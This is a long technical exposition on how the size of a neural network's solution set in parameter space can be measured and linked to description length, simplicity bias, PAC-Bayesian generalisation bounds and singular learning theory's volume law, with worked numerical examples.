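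A box with independent uniform weights has these advantages too, but the width of the initialisation distribution is also not arbitrary, because the programmer has already chosen it. The best argument for making this distribution the default is that the average number of guesses, 1/F(ε), is then the average number of fresh starts of the actual training program.

A Gaussian measure has a drawback for networks whose weights grow during training, because Gaussian weight vectors in many dimensions nearly all have about the same length. When d weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the squared length of the weight vector is the sum of d squares that average σ² each, so the length is close to σ√d. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7σ, however large d is. With a million weights, the length is about 1,000σ, and a draw as short as 990σ or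 as long as 1,010σ practically never happens.

A Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but when d is large, nearly all its probability lies in a thin shell. This is because the volume at distance r from the origin grows as r^(d−1) while the density falls as exp(−r²/2σ²), and their product peaks close to σ√d. *Shortcomings of series of capacities for real-constrained neural networks in complex spaces* (2026) relies on this concentration to treat a Gaussian and a uniform distribution on a sphere as equivalent when calculating how much of weight space fits a set of patterns, provided the Gaussian concentrates at the sphere's radius.

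For large d, the probability that a draw is at least c times as long as usual (with c above 1) is roughly

2^(−d × (c² − 1 − 2 ln c)/(2 ln 2)).

With a million parameters, a vector 1% longer than usual takes about 144 bits, one 10% longer takes about 14,000 bits, and one twice as long takes about 1.16 million bits.

The figure for 10% is the difference between two much larger numbers. The density at 1,100σ from the origin is lower than at 1,000σ by a factor of about 2^151,000. If the region of good networks grows by 10% in every direction when the weights grow by 10%, its volume rises by a factor of about 2^137,500, and its measure falls by a net 14,000 bits. If the region stays the same size, its measure falls by the full 151,000 bits.

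This reduces the local volume around the trained network. It affects F(ε) only if low loss requires long weight vectors, since F(ε) also counts any solutions in the shell. Whether low loss requires them can depend on the loss function. In a ReLU classifier without biases, multiplying all weights by the same positive number multiplies all outputs by a common factor, so the largest output stays the largest and the error rate doesn't change. If the threshold is on the error rate, F(ε) depends only on the directions of the weight vectors, as it did on the circle, and growth in their length doesn't reduce it.

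Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, also penalises low confidence. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights pushes this loss towards zero. It may then be impossible for any network in the shell to reach a very low threshold, and some of the bits measure how confident the network is rather than how hard it was to get the labels right.

Widening the Gaussian until it fits the trained weights would remove the penalty on them, but the new width would come from training, so the baseline would no longer describe what happens without training. Some initialisation distributions also need changes before they can serve as a reference for local volumes. If the initial weights are uniform over a bounded range, a trained network with even one weight well outside that range has a local volume of zero. The same happens if biases always start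 at exactly zero and training moves them.

### Fisher volume

Another approach measures volume by how much the network's outputs change. The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to small changes in its parameters. Using this matrix as the metric G gives more volume to regions where small steps produce easily distinguishable models. The Jeffreys prior is uniform with respect to this volume.

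A coin that lands heads with probability p has Fisher information 1/(p(1 − p)). The information is large near 0 and 1, because a change from 0.001 to 0.01 is easier to detect than one from 0.5 to 0.509. Under the Jeffreys prior, p lies below 0.01 with probability 6.4%, compared with 1% under a uniform prior on p. The Jeffreys prior still gives 6.4% if the coin is described by its odds or log odds, so the probability doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. *Jeffrey's prior sampling of deep sigmoidal networks* (2017) uses the prior for this reason, to sample evenly from the functions that its networks can compute.

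The method fails for most networks because the determinant of the Fisher matrix is zero wherever some direction in parameter space leaves the outputs unchanged. In a ReLU network, rescaling the weights gives such a direction at every setting except where the relevant weights are all zero. The solution set and the whole space then both have zero volume, so the fraction is 0/0. Sigmoid units, which squash their input into a fixed range, don't have this rescaling symmetry, but large networks have the same problem even without symmetries. If we calculate the matrix from 50,000 images and ten outputs, at most 500,000 independent directions can affect it, so a network with a million parameters has at least 500,000 independent directions that don't. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes networks of virtually any architecture as singular, meaning that the matrix is not positive-definite for at least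 some parameter settings.

The usual numerical fix, damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. This makes the determinant positive, but the volume no longer measures only changes in the output, as Kristiadi and colleagues point out. Unused directions also become infinitely long again. Even without redundancy, the total Fisher volume may be infinite. *Debiasing inference in large-scale structure with non-flat volume measures* (2025), a cosmology paper, therefore treats the Jeffreys prior as a volume rather than a probability distribution.

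Merging equivalent settings first avoids some of these zeros, but a more fundamental problem is that a volume spread evenly over distinguishable functions discards the information about which functions occupy a lot of parameter space. We need that information to know how often random weights do well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) deliberately builds a code unlike the Jeffreys prior to keep it.

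### Counting floating-point numbers

A computer stores each weight in a finite number of bits, so in principle we can count the possible settings. With standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, the score is at most 32 bits per parameter. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing the language model Pythia 31M, or one that behaves almost identically, from its initialisation distribution is one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter, though their method tends to overestimate the number of bits.

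Giving every floating-point number equal weight produces a distribution that is far from uniform on the real line. The 32-bit format has 8,388,608 numbers from 1 up to 2, the same number from 2 up to 4, and the same number from 1/2 up to 1. In absolute value, about 46% of the finite numbers are smaller than 1/1024 and slightly more than half are at least 1, with the largest about 3 × 10^38. A network drawn this way would have many weights that are practically zero and many that are extremely large, and its outputs would often overflow.

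The counting measure does have the advantage of removing the factor of 2^77,400. Doubling a floating-point number only raises its exponent by one, so doubling one layer and halving the next maps floating-point settings to each other one for one, apart from numbers at the ends of the range. But the count depends on the storage format, and changing from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers at least halves the upper limit on the score even if the network behaves the same. Binary networks, such as those Pakman and colleagues study, avoid the problem of choosing a measure over a continuous space, since each weight has only two possible values and giving them equal probability is a natural choice.

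### Functions instead of parameters

Since the loss depends only on the function the network computes, we can also define the measure over functions. Drawing weights from μ0 gives a probability distribution over the functions they compute. The probability that a function drawn from this distribution has loss at most ε is exactly F(ε), so the score doesn't change. Rescaled or reordered copies of a network all add to the probability of the one function they share.

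This makes it possible to compare networks with different numbers of parameters. One network might multiply its input by a single weight w, and another by a product of two weights, ab. Both can compute every line through the origin. If all the weights are standard Gaussians, the slope lies between −0.1 and 0.1 with probability 8% in the first network and 22% in the second. Reaching that range scores 3.6 bits in the first and 2.2 bits in the second, because the redundant parameter makes slopes near zero more common.

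The distribution over functions still depends on μ0, and it is harder to work with. When outputs are real numbers, any particular function usually has probability zero, so researchers have to group functions, for example by the labels they give to a fixed set of inputs, and that grouping is a further choice.

### Comparisons that survive a change of measure

Some statements hold under every measure. For example, a lower loss never scores fewer bits than a higher one. For ReLU classifiers without biases, when the threshold is on errors, F(ε) is also the same under any rotationally symmetric distribution that never produces all-zero weights, such as a Gaussian of any width or a uniform distribution on a sphere.

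Comparisons between two solution sets are less reliable because they can depend on the measure. If both sets fit inside a box, widening it adds the same number of bits to both scores, so their difference stays the same. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a post on singular learning theory (a geometric theory of models with redundant parameters), accordingly says that relative rather than absolute volumes matter. But switching from a box to a Gaussian can create a difference. Two regions of equal size have the same score in the box, but if one lies 1,000σ from the origin and the other 1,100σ, their scores under the Gaussian differ by 151,000 bits.

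A larger change in density can reverse a larger gap between two scores. If the new density is everywhere between a and b times the old one, the difference between the scores changes by at most log2(b/a) bits. For example, changing the density of each of a million independent weights by up to 1% in either direction changes the difference by at most about 29,000 bits, which could reverse a gap of 10,000 bits but not one of 100,000.

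The rate at which volume shrinks depends less on the choice of measure than the volume itself does. As the tolerated excess loss ε goes to zero, the volume of near-optimal settings is roughly c × ε^λ, where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient (there can also be a logarithmic factor). Each halving of ε then adds about λ bits of measured optimisation. Switching to a new density can change only c, provided the new density stays between two positive constants near the solutions. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly assumes a reference density that is positive at every exact solution. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes the local version of λ as an invariant of the population loss, the average loss over all the data that could have occurred.

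λ can change when the conditions on the density and the coordinates fail. With a single weight w and loss w², the solutions are the values between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the density is proportional to |w|, which vanishes at the solution, λ becomes 1. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* says that reparametrisation doesn't affect volume scaling, but this requires a change of coordinates that is smooth in both directions. Setting w = t³ turns the loss into t⁶, and a uniform density over t gives λ = 1/6.

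Even when changing the measure leaves the learning coefficient λ unchanged, λ only describes a limit. At the loss a real network reaches, a shift of 14,000 bits in the constant term can matter more than the difference between two learning coefficients.

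## From the size of the solution set to the length of a description

Once we have chosen a reference distribution, we can read B(ε) as the length of a message. This supports the popular explanation that neural networks generalise because good solutions fill a large part of parameter space and so have short descriptions, which tend to predict well. Some parts of this argument are exact, but others need strong assumptions. How well the argument holds depends a lot on whether the message describes some good solution, the particular function that training found, or only the training labels.

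### A shared list of random networks

Suppose a sender wants to give a receiver any network with loss at most ε. Before either of them sees the data, they agree on a long list of independent draws from μ0. The sender goes down the list to the first solution and sends its position. As with Guess and Check, the position is 2^B on average, so it takes about B binary digits to write.

If the receiver knows F(ε), the best code for the position uses about B + 1.44 bits on average when B is large. If the receiver doesn't know F(ε), the sender must also indicate where the number ends, which takes roughly 2 log2 B more bits, or about 20 when B is 1,000.

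The sender and receiver don't have to write the list down, because both can run the same pseudorandom generator from the same seed. Provided the generator's output is as good as random for this purpose, some solution always has a description of about B bits, plus a fixed number of bits to specify the generator and the architecture. This shows that a short description exists, but the method is impractical for compression because the sender has to test about 2^B networks to find a solution.

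It also doesn't make the trained network compressible. The earlier network has 1,000 weights with 16 possible values each. If one in 2^100 of its settings is a solution, the list can specify some solution in about 100 bits. But there are 2^3,900 solutions, and if training is equally likely to end at any of them, identifying the one it found takes another 3,900 bits.

### The bits that choose among solutions

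Many of those 3,900 bits may be irrelevant, because different settings can compute the same function. Let P(f) be the probability that a draw from μ0 computes the function f. A code can give an item of probability p a codeword of about −log2 p bits, and no code does better on average. Grünwald and Roos (2019) therefore call the negative log probability a "code length" in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*.

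A function f in the solution set makes up a share P(f)/F(ε) of it, so

−log2 P(f) = B(ε) − log2(P(f)/F(ε)).

If we draw f from μ0 restricted to the solution set, the last term averages to the entropy H of f within the set. The expected code length is therefore

B(ε) + H.

The first B bits specify that f is a solution, and the other H bits specify which one. A small B makes the trained function compressible only if H is small too. If training favours some solutions over others, the average code length can be higher or lower than B + H, but it can't be below B, because no function is more probable than the set that contains it.

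When μ0 is uniform over a finite number of settings, we can also account for the redundancy. In the network above, H of the 3,900 bits specify the function, and the rest specify which of the settings that compute it is used. We can't tell from B how many bits go to each.

There are 256 Boolean functions of three inputs, since each function assigns a yes or a no to each of the eight combinations of inputs, or rows. Suppose the training data include labels for five rows. Eight functions fit, one for each way of filling in the other three rows. If all 256 functions are equally likely under μ0, F(0) is 8/256, B is 5 bits and H is 3 bits. The code length is 8 bits, the same as without training data, and a random solution gets each unlabelled row right half the time.

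Now suppose that the true function has probability 1/16 and the other 255 share the rest equally, so that each has probability 1/272. The true function and seven others fit the data, so F(0) = 24/272 and B is about 3.5 bits. The true function makes up 17/24 of the solution set, or 71%, and a random solution gets each unlabelled row right 83% of the time.

| Prior over functions | Labelled rows | B (bits) | H (bits) | Expected code length (bits) | True function's share of solutions |
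|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3% |
| Uniform | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Uniform | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 100% |
| True function at 1/16 | 3 | 2.50 | 4.14 | 6.64 | 35% |
| True function at 1/16 | 5 | 3.50 | 1.69 | 5.19 | 71% |
| True function at 1/16 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

If the labels are correct, the true function always stays in the solution set, so B can't exceed −log2 P of the true function, however much data there is.

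Predictions can still be bad when B is low. Suppose the prior favours a wrong function that agrees with the true one on the five labelled rows. B is again 3.5 bits, but the true function now fills only 1/24 of the solution set, or about 4%, a smaller share than under the uniform prior.

### Getting bits back

A sender who doesn't care which solution the receiver gets can recover the H bits through bits-back coding, which uses the choice of solution to carry a second message. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the method to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*.

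In the Boolean example with the uniform prior, suppose the receiver knows which five rows have labels but not what the labels are. The sender also has three unrelated bits to send, say 101. The sender and receiver have agreed on an order for the eight functions that fit the labels, so the sender uses 101 to choose one of them and transmits it in 8 bits. The receiver reads the five labels off the function, lists the eight functions with those labels, and recovers 101 from the chosen function's position in the list. Sending the labels therefore takes a net 8 − 3 = 5 bits.

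In general, the sender uses the second message to draw a setting θ from a distribution Q, then transmits θ with a code based on μ0, along with any corrections needed to reproduce the labels. The receiver can then reconstruct the training data, repeat the training procedure to find Q, and recover −log2 Q(θ) bits of the second message. After subtracting the recovered bits, the average description length of the weights is KL(Q‖μ0). Rounding the weights more finely increases the length of the code for θ and the number of bits recovered by the same amount, so the procedure also works for real-valued weights. If Q is μ0 restricted to the solution set, the net description length is exactly B(ε).

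For a perfect fit, B(0) is therefore the description length of the training labels, given the inputs. Grünwald and Roos describe a standard code, the Bayesian universal code, that assigns data the average of their probability under all parameter settings, weighted by a prior. For a network that either fits the labels or doesn't, this average is F(0). In the example, the biased prior compresses five labels to 3.5 bits, and the uniform prior doesn't compress them at all. A two-part code, which first describes one function and then uses it to describe the data, needs 4 bits with the biased prior and 8 bits with the uniform prior, because it also encodes the choice of function.

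Hinton and van Camp argue that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs of the training cases. They limit this information by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, and adjust the noise level during learning to balance the expected squared error against the information. For example, if the prior on a weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight centred on 0 takes 2.3 bits to describe when its noise has standard deviation 1/8, and 9.3 bits when the noise has standard deviation 1/1024. If the weight can tolerate noise as wide as the prior, it takes no bits.

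*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* applies the same calculation to a region around a trained network, with Q uniform over the region. If μ0 is also uniform, the description length of the parameters is minus the log of the region's probability. If μ0 is Gaussian, the description length exceeds minus the log of that probability, because Q no longer matches μ0 within the region. The full description length also includes the bits needed to encode the training data with networks from the region, so a large region whose networks predict poorly needn't give the shortest description.

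### Counting free parameters

*Broad Basins and Data Compression*, a post from a 2022 research sprint, examines a less formal version of the argument. A network that memorises data must store it in its weights. If it compresses the data, it should need fewer weights, which leaves the rest free to vary without raising the loss. The solution should then lie in a broad, flat region.

The post first measures compression by the dimension of the set of zero-loss settings. Subtracting this from the total number of parameters gives, loosely, the number of parameters in use. However, this ignores how precisely each of them must be set. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, and needs ten of them to lie in particular intervals. If each interval is 1/128 wide, B is 80 bits, and if each is 1/2 wide, B is 20 bits, although ten weights are in use both times. (The learning coefficient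 λ generalises such a count to sets of more complicated shape.)

The dimension was also a poor guide to where training ends. The post describes an experiment that trained small networks 150 times on XOR, a task with four data points, and counted the directions in which the loss had almost no curvature. Most runs were expected to end with the highest possible count, but the most common count was a little below the maximum, and wider networks reached the maximum less often. One commenter suggested that the walls of a basin matter as well as its floor, because a narrow hole may be harder to fall into than a wide funnel with a single point at the bottom. The count can also include directions that are not free, because the loss can have no curvature along a direction at the minimum and still rise further out.

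The post then replaces the dimension with the KL divergence between the distribution of trained networks and a prior, which brings it close to bits-back coding. It also notes that a description can be short either because the function is simple or because it doesn't matter which of many functions we choose. A second commenter proposed separating directions that don't change the function from those that lead to different but equally good functions. In the earlier identity, only directions that change the function contribute to H.

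The paper concedes that its argument is close to empty, because it has to measure description length with the network's own implicit prior, and large regions have short codes under that prior by definition. To learn anything about simplicity in a more ordinary sense, we need an independent measure of it.

### Are common functions simple?

The usual independent measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a universal computer. The choice of computer changes K(x) by at most a constant. No general method can calculate K(x), so researchers use compression algorithms instead in experiments.

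Algorithmic information theory connects complexity with probability through the coding theorem. If we feed random bits to a universal computer as a program, the probability that it outputs x satisfies

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. The lower bound holds because the shortest program for x has K(x) bits, and random bits match it with probability 2^(−K(x)).

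A neural network architecture is not a universal computer, but it does turn random parameters into functions. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, prove a version of the upper bound for any computable map with finitely many inputs:

1. List every input, run the map on each, and record the probability of every output.
2. From these probabilities, construct a code that gives an output x a codeword of about −log2 P(x) bits.
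3. Describe x by its codeword.

A short program can do all this if it is given the map and the size of the map's input space. The complexity of x, given the map, is therefore at most −log2 P(x) plus a constant. In a network whose weights take finitely many values, a function that fills 1/2^20 of parameter space can be described in about 20 bits, given the architecture.

The condition matters because an architecture can itself contain a lot of information. For example, a network could have a million random bits built into it and a single switch that makes it output them. Half of all settings turn the switch on, so the resulting function takes 1 bit to describe given the architecture and about a million without it. Dingle and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the map's own description to be much shorter than that of a typical output. They also require the map to be nonlinear and to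 have many more inputs than outputs, and the complexity estimates assume that few outputs are pseudorandom strings that only look complex. In their tests, a random 32 × 32 matrix sent over half of its inputs to fewer than 0.1% of its outputs but showed no preference for simple outputs, while a simpler matrix of the same size did show one.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply this argument to neural networks. Their main example has seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one output. It has 2^128 possible functions, so a uniform distribution would give each a code length of 128 bits. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and found that the frequencies closely followed 1/(88.7r), where r is a function's rank from most to least common. Under this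 formula, the most common function has a code length of 6.5 bits. All the high-probability functions had low complexity by a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which finds repeated patterns in a string. The formula implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but this is a long extrapolation, since ten billion samples cover only about ten of them.

### Are simple functions common?

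For computable maps, there is only an upper bound on an output's probability. A universal computer has, by definition, a short program for every simple output, but a more limited map may be unlikely to produce some of those outputs.

A linear model makes the gap as large as possible. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by its own weight and adds up the results, and each weight has 16 possible values. The right value of every weight is 3, and each of 1,000 training examples tests a different weight by setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0. Only one setting of the weights fits all the examples, so B is 4,000 bits and H is 0. Yet the phrase "every weight is 3" describes that setting completely. A learner that preferred short descriptions could guess the pattern after a few examples, whereas a solution chosen at random from those that fit the first 500 examples gets each remaining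 weight right with probability 1/16.

How a model encodes its functions can matter more than what the functions are. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with a language in which every description ends with the marker END. Suppose the parameters are 100 random bits, and everything after the first END has no effect. A function with a 20-bit description, including the marker, then has probability at least 1/2^20, because the other 80 bits can take any value. If we instead draw uniformly from all valid descriptions of up to 100 bits, without padding, a 20-bit description is no more likely than a 100-bit one. The functions and their shortest descriptions are the same in both cases, but only the redundant encoding favours functions with short descriptions.

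Simple but rare outputs also occur outside artificial examples. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found many in data from a simple computing device, economic time series, predicted RNA structures and random polynomials. They also tried to predict which of two outputs was more probable by choosing the simpler one. For the computing device, the only one of the four sources they had sampled thoroughly, this worked 79% of the time when random inputs generated the two outputs, but only 63% of the time when they picked two outputs with equal probability from the whole list. Guessing would work 50% of the time.

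Together, these exceptions occupy little of the parameter space. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, which are scarce. For a network, suppose a function's code length −log2 P(f) exceeds its complexity by Δ bits. We can specify any parameter setting that computes the function by describing the function and then giving the setting's position among all those that compute it. This takes Δ fewer bits than writing the setting out in full. At most about one setting in 2^Δ has a description that short, so functions with a gap of Δ or more together fill at most about 1/2^Δ of the space.

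A random untrained network will therefore rarely compute a function much simpler than its code length suggests. But a solution set may fill only 1/2^B of the parameter space, so when Δ is no larger than B, the set can consist entirely of these rare networks. In the linear model, B is 4,000 and Δ is slightly less.

### From volume to test error

A small B still has consequences for test error, even without any claim about Kolmogorov complexity. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved error guarantees that hold for any prior over any set of functions, as long as the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Valle Pérez and colleagues give a tightened version for functions that fit all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the average test error e of a random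 solution satisfies

−ln(1 − e) ≤ (B(0) × ln 2 + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the average error is guaranteed to be at most 6.8% if B is 1,000 bits and at most 29% if B is 5,000 bits. At 10,000 bits, one for each yes-or-no label, the bound reaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. The bound is therefore useful only if the architecture compresses the labels to fewer than one bit each.

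Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for image datasets, with the ten classes merged into two and 10,000 training images. They estimated F(0) from a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. Inverting the formula gives a rough figure for the bits per label that their estimates imply. For the convolutional network, the results were:

| Dataset | Measured test error | Bound | Implied B per label (bits) |
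|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 32.0% | 48.5% | 0.96 |

The bounds rank the datasets correctly but are several times too high for MNIST. For a fully connected network on CIFAR10, the bound was 51.8%, which implies that the prior used more than one bit per label, worse than treating each label as a fair coin flip. Yet the trained network's error was 34.1%, so a high B doesn't show that a network will generalise badly. B adds up the surprise at every label, including the early ones, when the data have ruled out little, whereas test error depends only on predictions made after the last label.

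The bound also applies to random solutions, while the measured errors come from trained networks. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region nearly uniformly, which experiments on sampled networks can test. If the assumption fails, the theorem still holds for any distribution Q of trained functions, but with KL(Q‖P) in place of B. For a program that always outputs the same function f, KL(Q‖P) equals −log2 P(f), which includes the bits needed to specify f within the solution set.

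The general theorem also allows training errors, so the argument still applies to thresholds above zero. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) extends the result from the average over random solutions to a single random solution. The learner draws a function with a probability that falls exponentially with its training error. The bound on that function's test error holds with high probability, and it is lower when functions with similar or smaller training error have a larger prior volume.

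### When a small network could do the job

To use these bounds without measuring F(0), we need some reason to think it isn't too small. Buzaglo and colleagues suppose that a small "teacher" network generated the labels and a larger "student" network of the same depth has to learn them. Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. As in the Boolean example, B(0) is then at most −log2 p.

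Their proof is close to the shared-list code, since a learner using Guess and Check can draw its list of students before seeing the data. One of the first few multiples of 1/p students very probably computes the teacher's function, so the learner is in effect choosing from a finite list of about that length. A student with test error above e fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − e)^N. To make it unlikely that any bad student on the list fits, N only has to grow with the logarithm of the list's length. If p is below 1/2 and δ below 1/5, it is enough to have more than

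(−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ))/e

examples for a random solution to have error below e with probability at least 1 − δ. This covers a single random solution as well as the average.

They bound p by counting how many of the student's weights must take particular values. Suppose each weight has Q possible values, including zero, all equally likely, and that a unit with input zero outputs zero. A student reproduces the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and ignore all the surplus units. The weights from surplus units into the copying units must be zero, but the weights into surplus units can be anything.

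For example, let both networks have ten inputs, two hidden layers and one output, with five units in each hidden layer of the teacher and 1,000 in each of the student. If Q is 16, the figures are:

| Quantity | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91 | 364 |
| Student parameters that must take particular values | 6,061 | 24,244 |
| All student parameters | 1,013,001 | 4,052,004 |

B(0) is therefore at most 24,244 bits, although the student has about four million bits of parameters. About 168,000 examples are enough for a random solution to have error below 10% with 95% probability, whereas a bound that counts every student parameter would require 28 million. The 24,244-bit limit is still far above the teacher's 364 bits, mainly because each copied unit in the second layer must be unaffected by 995 surplus units in the first. Giving every unit an adjustable scale factor lowers the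 limit to 16,328 bits, because setting a unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off at once.

The argument depends on the prior over functions. Every parameter setting has the same probability, so choosing the solution with the most probable parameters would be useless. A learner that instead chose the most probable function that fits would need about as many examples as random sampling does.

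We can also use the theorem to rule out teachers. If we measured a B(0) of 30,000 bits for the student without scale factors, we could conclude that no five-unit teacher produced the labels.

For real data, nobody knows whether a suitable teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be to account for the test errors of two standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For ResNet18, with an error of 30%, the teacher would have about 241,000 parameters and an eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18 itself. For ResNet50, with an error of 25%, it would have about 159,000 parameters and a twentieth as many channels. A teacher that small might exist even if ordinary training can't find it.

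The bound is also weaker outside its original setting. If the teacher itself makes some errors, the number of examples needed grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e. For continuous weights, the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and requires the data to keep a minimum angle from the teacher's decision boundaries. With Gaussian inputs, this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than with discrete weights.

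The learner in the theorem guesses at random, so the result doesn't cover gradient descent, but it does limit how much of the solution set bad solutions can fill. In the case without scale factors, with 200,000 training examples, solutions with errors of 10% or more fill less than about one part in 10^231 of the solution set, for all but an equally small fraction of training sets. Gradient descent could still end at one of these solutions, but only by strongly favouring a tiny part of the solution set.

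## How volume shrinks with the loss threshold, and what compression experiments show

Singular learning theory gives a general law for how the volume of the solution set shrinks as the loss threshold approaches the lowest achievable loss. In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues used this law to predict how far language models can be compressed, and tested the prediction on public models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The law is a theorem, but the argument connecting it to the experiments includes several less rigorous steps.

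### From a bowl to the general law

Let ε be the tolerated excess over the loss at a minimum. In the simplest case, the loss curves upwards equally in every direction, like a bowl, and the excess loss with d weights is w1² + … + wd². The settings within the tolerance fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Halving ε divides this volume by 2^(d/2), which for 100 weights is a factor of 2^50, or 50 bits. Making the bowl steeper in some directions multiplies the volume by a constant but leaves the exponent at d/2.

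Networks rarely have bowl-shaped minima, because symmetries and unused weights leave some directions free. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, showed that the volume near a minimum still follows

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−ln ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. Besides the learning coefficient λ and the constant c, the law has a logarithmic factor, which depends on a positive whole number m, called the multiplicity. For a bowl, λ is d/2 and m is 1. Free directions lower λ.

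Three losses with two weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, show how this works:

- If the excess loss is w1² + w2², the solutions fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.
- If it is w1² alone, they fill a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.
- If it is w1²w2², the solutions are the settings where |w1w2| is at most √ε. They form a cross along the two axes, with arms that narrow away from the centre. Its area is 2√ε × (ln(1/ε) + 2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

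Dividing each area by 4, the area of the whole square, gives the solution fraction and the score:

| Excess loss | λ | m | B at ε = 10^−2 | B at ε = 10^−4 | B at ε = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 6.99 bits | 13.64 bits | 20.28 bits |
| w1² | 1/2 | 1 | 3.32 bits | 6.64 bits | 9.97 bits |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.60 bits | 4.16 bits | 6.98 bits |

The tolerance ε falls by a factor of 100, or 6.64 halvings, from each column to the next. Each halving adds one bit for the disc and half a bit for the strip. For the cross, each halving adds about 0.39 bits between the first two columns and 0.43 between the last two. This rate approaches half a bit as ε shrinks, but it doesn't come within 0.01 of half a bit until ε falls to about 10^−43.

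When the loss is a product of powers, as in the last two cases, we can read λ off the exponents. A weight with exponent k contributes 1/k, λ is the smallest contribution, and m is the number of weights that share it. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example w1²w2⁴, for which λ is 1/4. For other losses, we first change coordinates until the loss becomes such a product. In polar coordinates, the disc's loss is r², but the area of a thin ring also grows in proportion to r, and this extra factor raises λ from 1/2 to 1. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, so λ is always rational. Finding those coordinates for a real network is usually infeasible.

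### What the slope leaves out

Taking logarithms of the law gives

B(ε) ≈ λ log2(1/ε) − (m − 1) log2 ln(1/ε) − log2 c,

where c now also includes the density of the reference distribution. For small ε, the cost of about λ bits per halving is therefore the slope of B, and knowing the slope of a line doesn't tell us its height.

For example, changing the excess loss of a single weight from w² to (1000w)² makes the interval of solutions a thousand times narrower. λ stays at 1/2, but B rises by about 10 bits at every tolerance. Making the same change to each of a million weights raises B by about ten million bits and still doesn't change λ.

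The slope at a practical tolerance can also differ from λ. Suppose the excess loss is 0.01w² + w⁴. When ε is far below 10^−4, the first term dominates and halving ε reduces the log volume by half a bit, so λ is 1/2. At ε = 0.1, the second term dominates and halving ε reduces the log volume by about a quarter of a bit. The sceptical post *my impression of singular learning theory* makes the general point that the theory's non-trivial content concerns ever narrower intervals of loss around the minimum.

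F(ε) also counts solutions near every other minimum, but λ measured at one trained network gives no information about how many other solutions there are.

### A code built from volumes

Urdshals and colleagues turn the volume law into a statement about data compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n independent examples from a true distribution q. The sender and receiver share a model, which assigns a probability distribution to every parameter setting. The two-part code works as follows:

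1. Before seeing the data, they agree on a finite list of distributions from the model. The list is fine enough that every distribution in the model lies within a KL divergence of about 1/n from one on the list.
2. The sender finds the distribution in the model that fits the n examples best, and rounds it to the nearest one on the list.
3. The sender transmits that choice with a codeword of about −log V bits, where V is the volume of parameter settings whose distributions lie within the tolerance of the chosen one. Common distributions therefore get short codewords.
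4. The sender transmits the examples in the code that is ideal for the chosen distribution.

The redundancy is the number of extra bits compared with the code that is ideal for q itself. Step 4 contributes only a bounded amount, because the chosen distribution is within order 1/n of q and this small mismatch occurs n times. Step 3 contributes −log V(ε) with ε of order 1/n, and substituting this into the volume law gives a redundancy of

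λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. For a bowl-shaped minimum, the first term is the classical (d/2) log n, so a low λ means that a model can be much more compressible than its parameter count suggests.

A tolerance of order 1/n is the best choice up to a constant. With a list of tolerance ε, the mismatch adds about nε nats and the description of the distribution adds about λ ln(1/ε), so the total is smallest at ε = λ/n. A much finer list wastes bits, because even the best fit to n examples is off by order 1/n.

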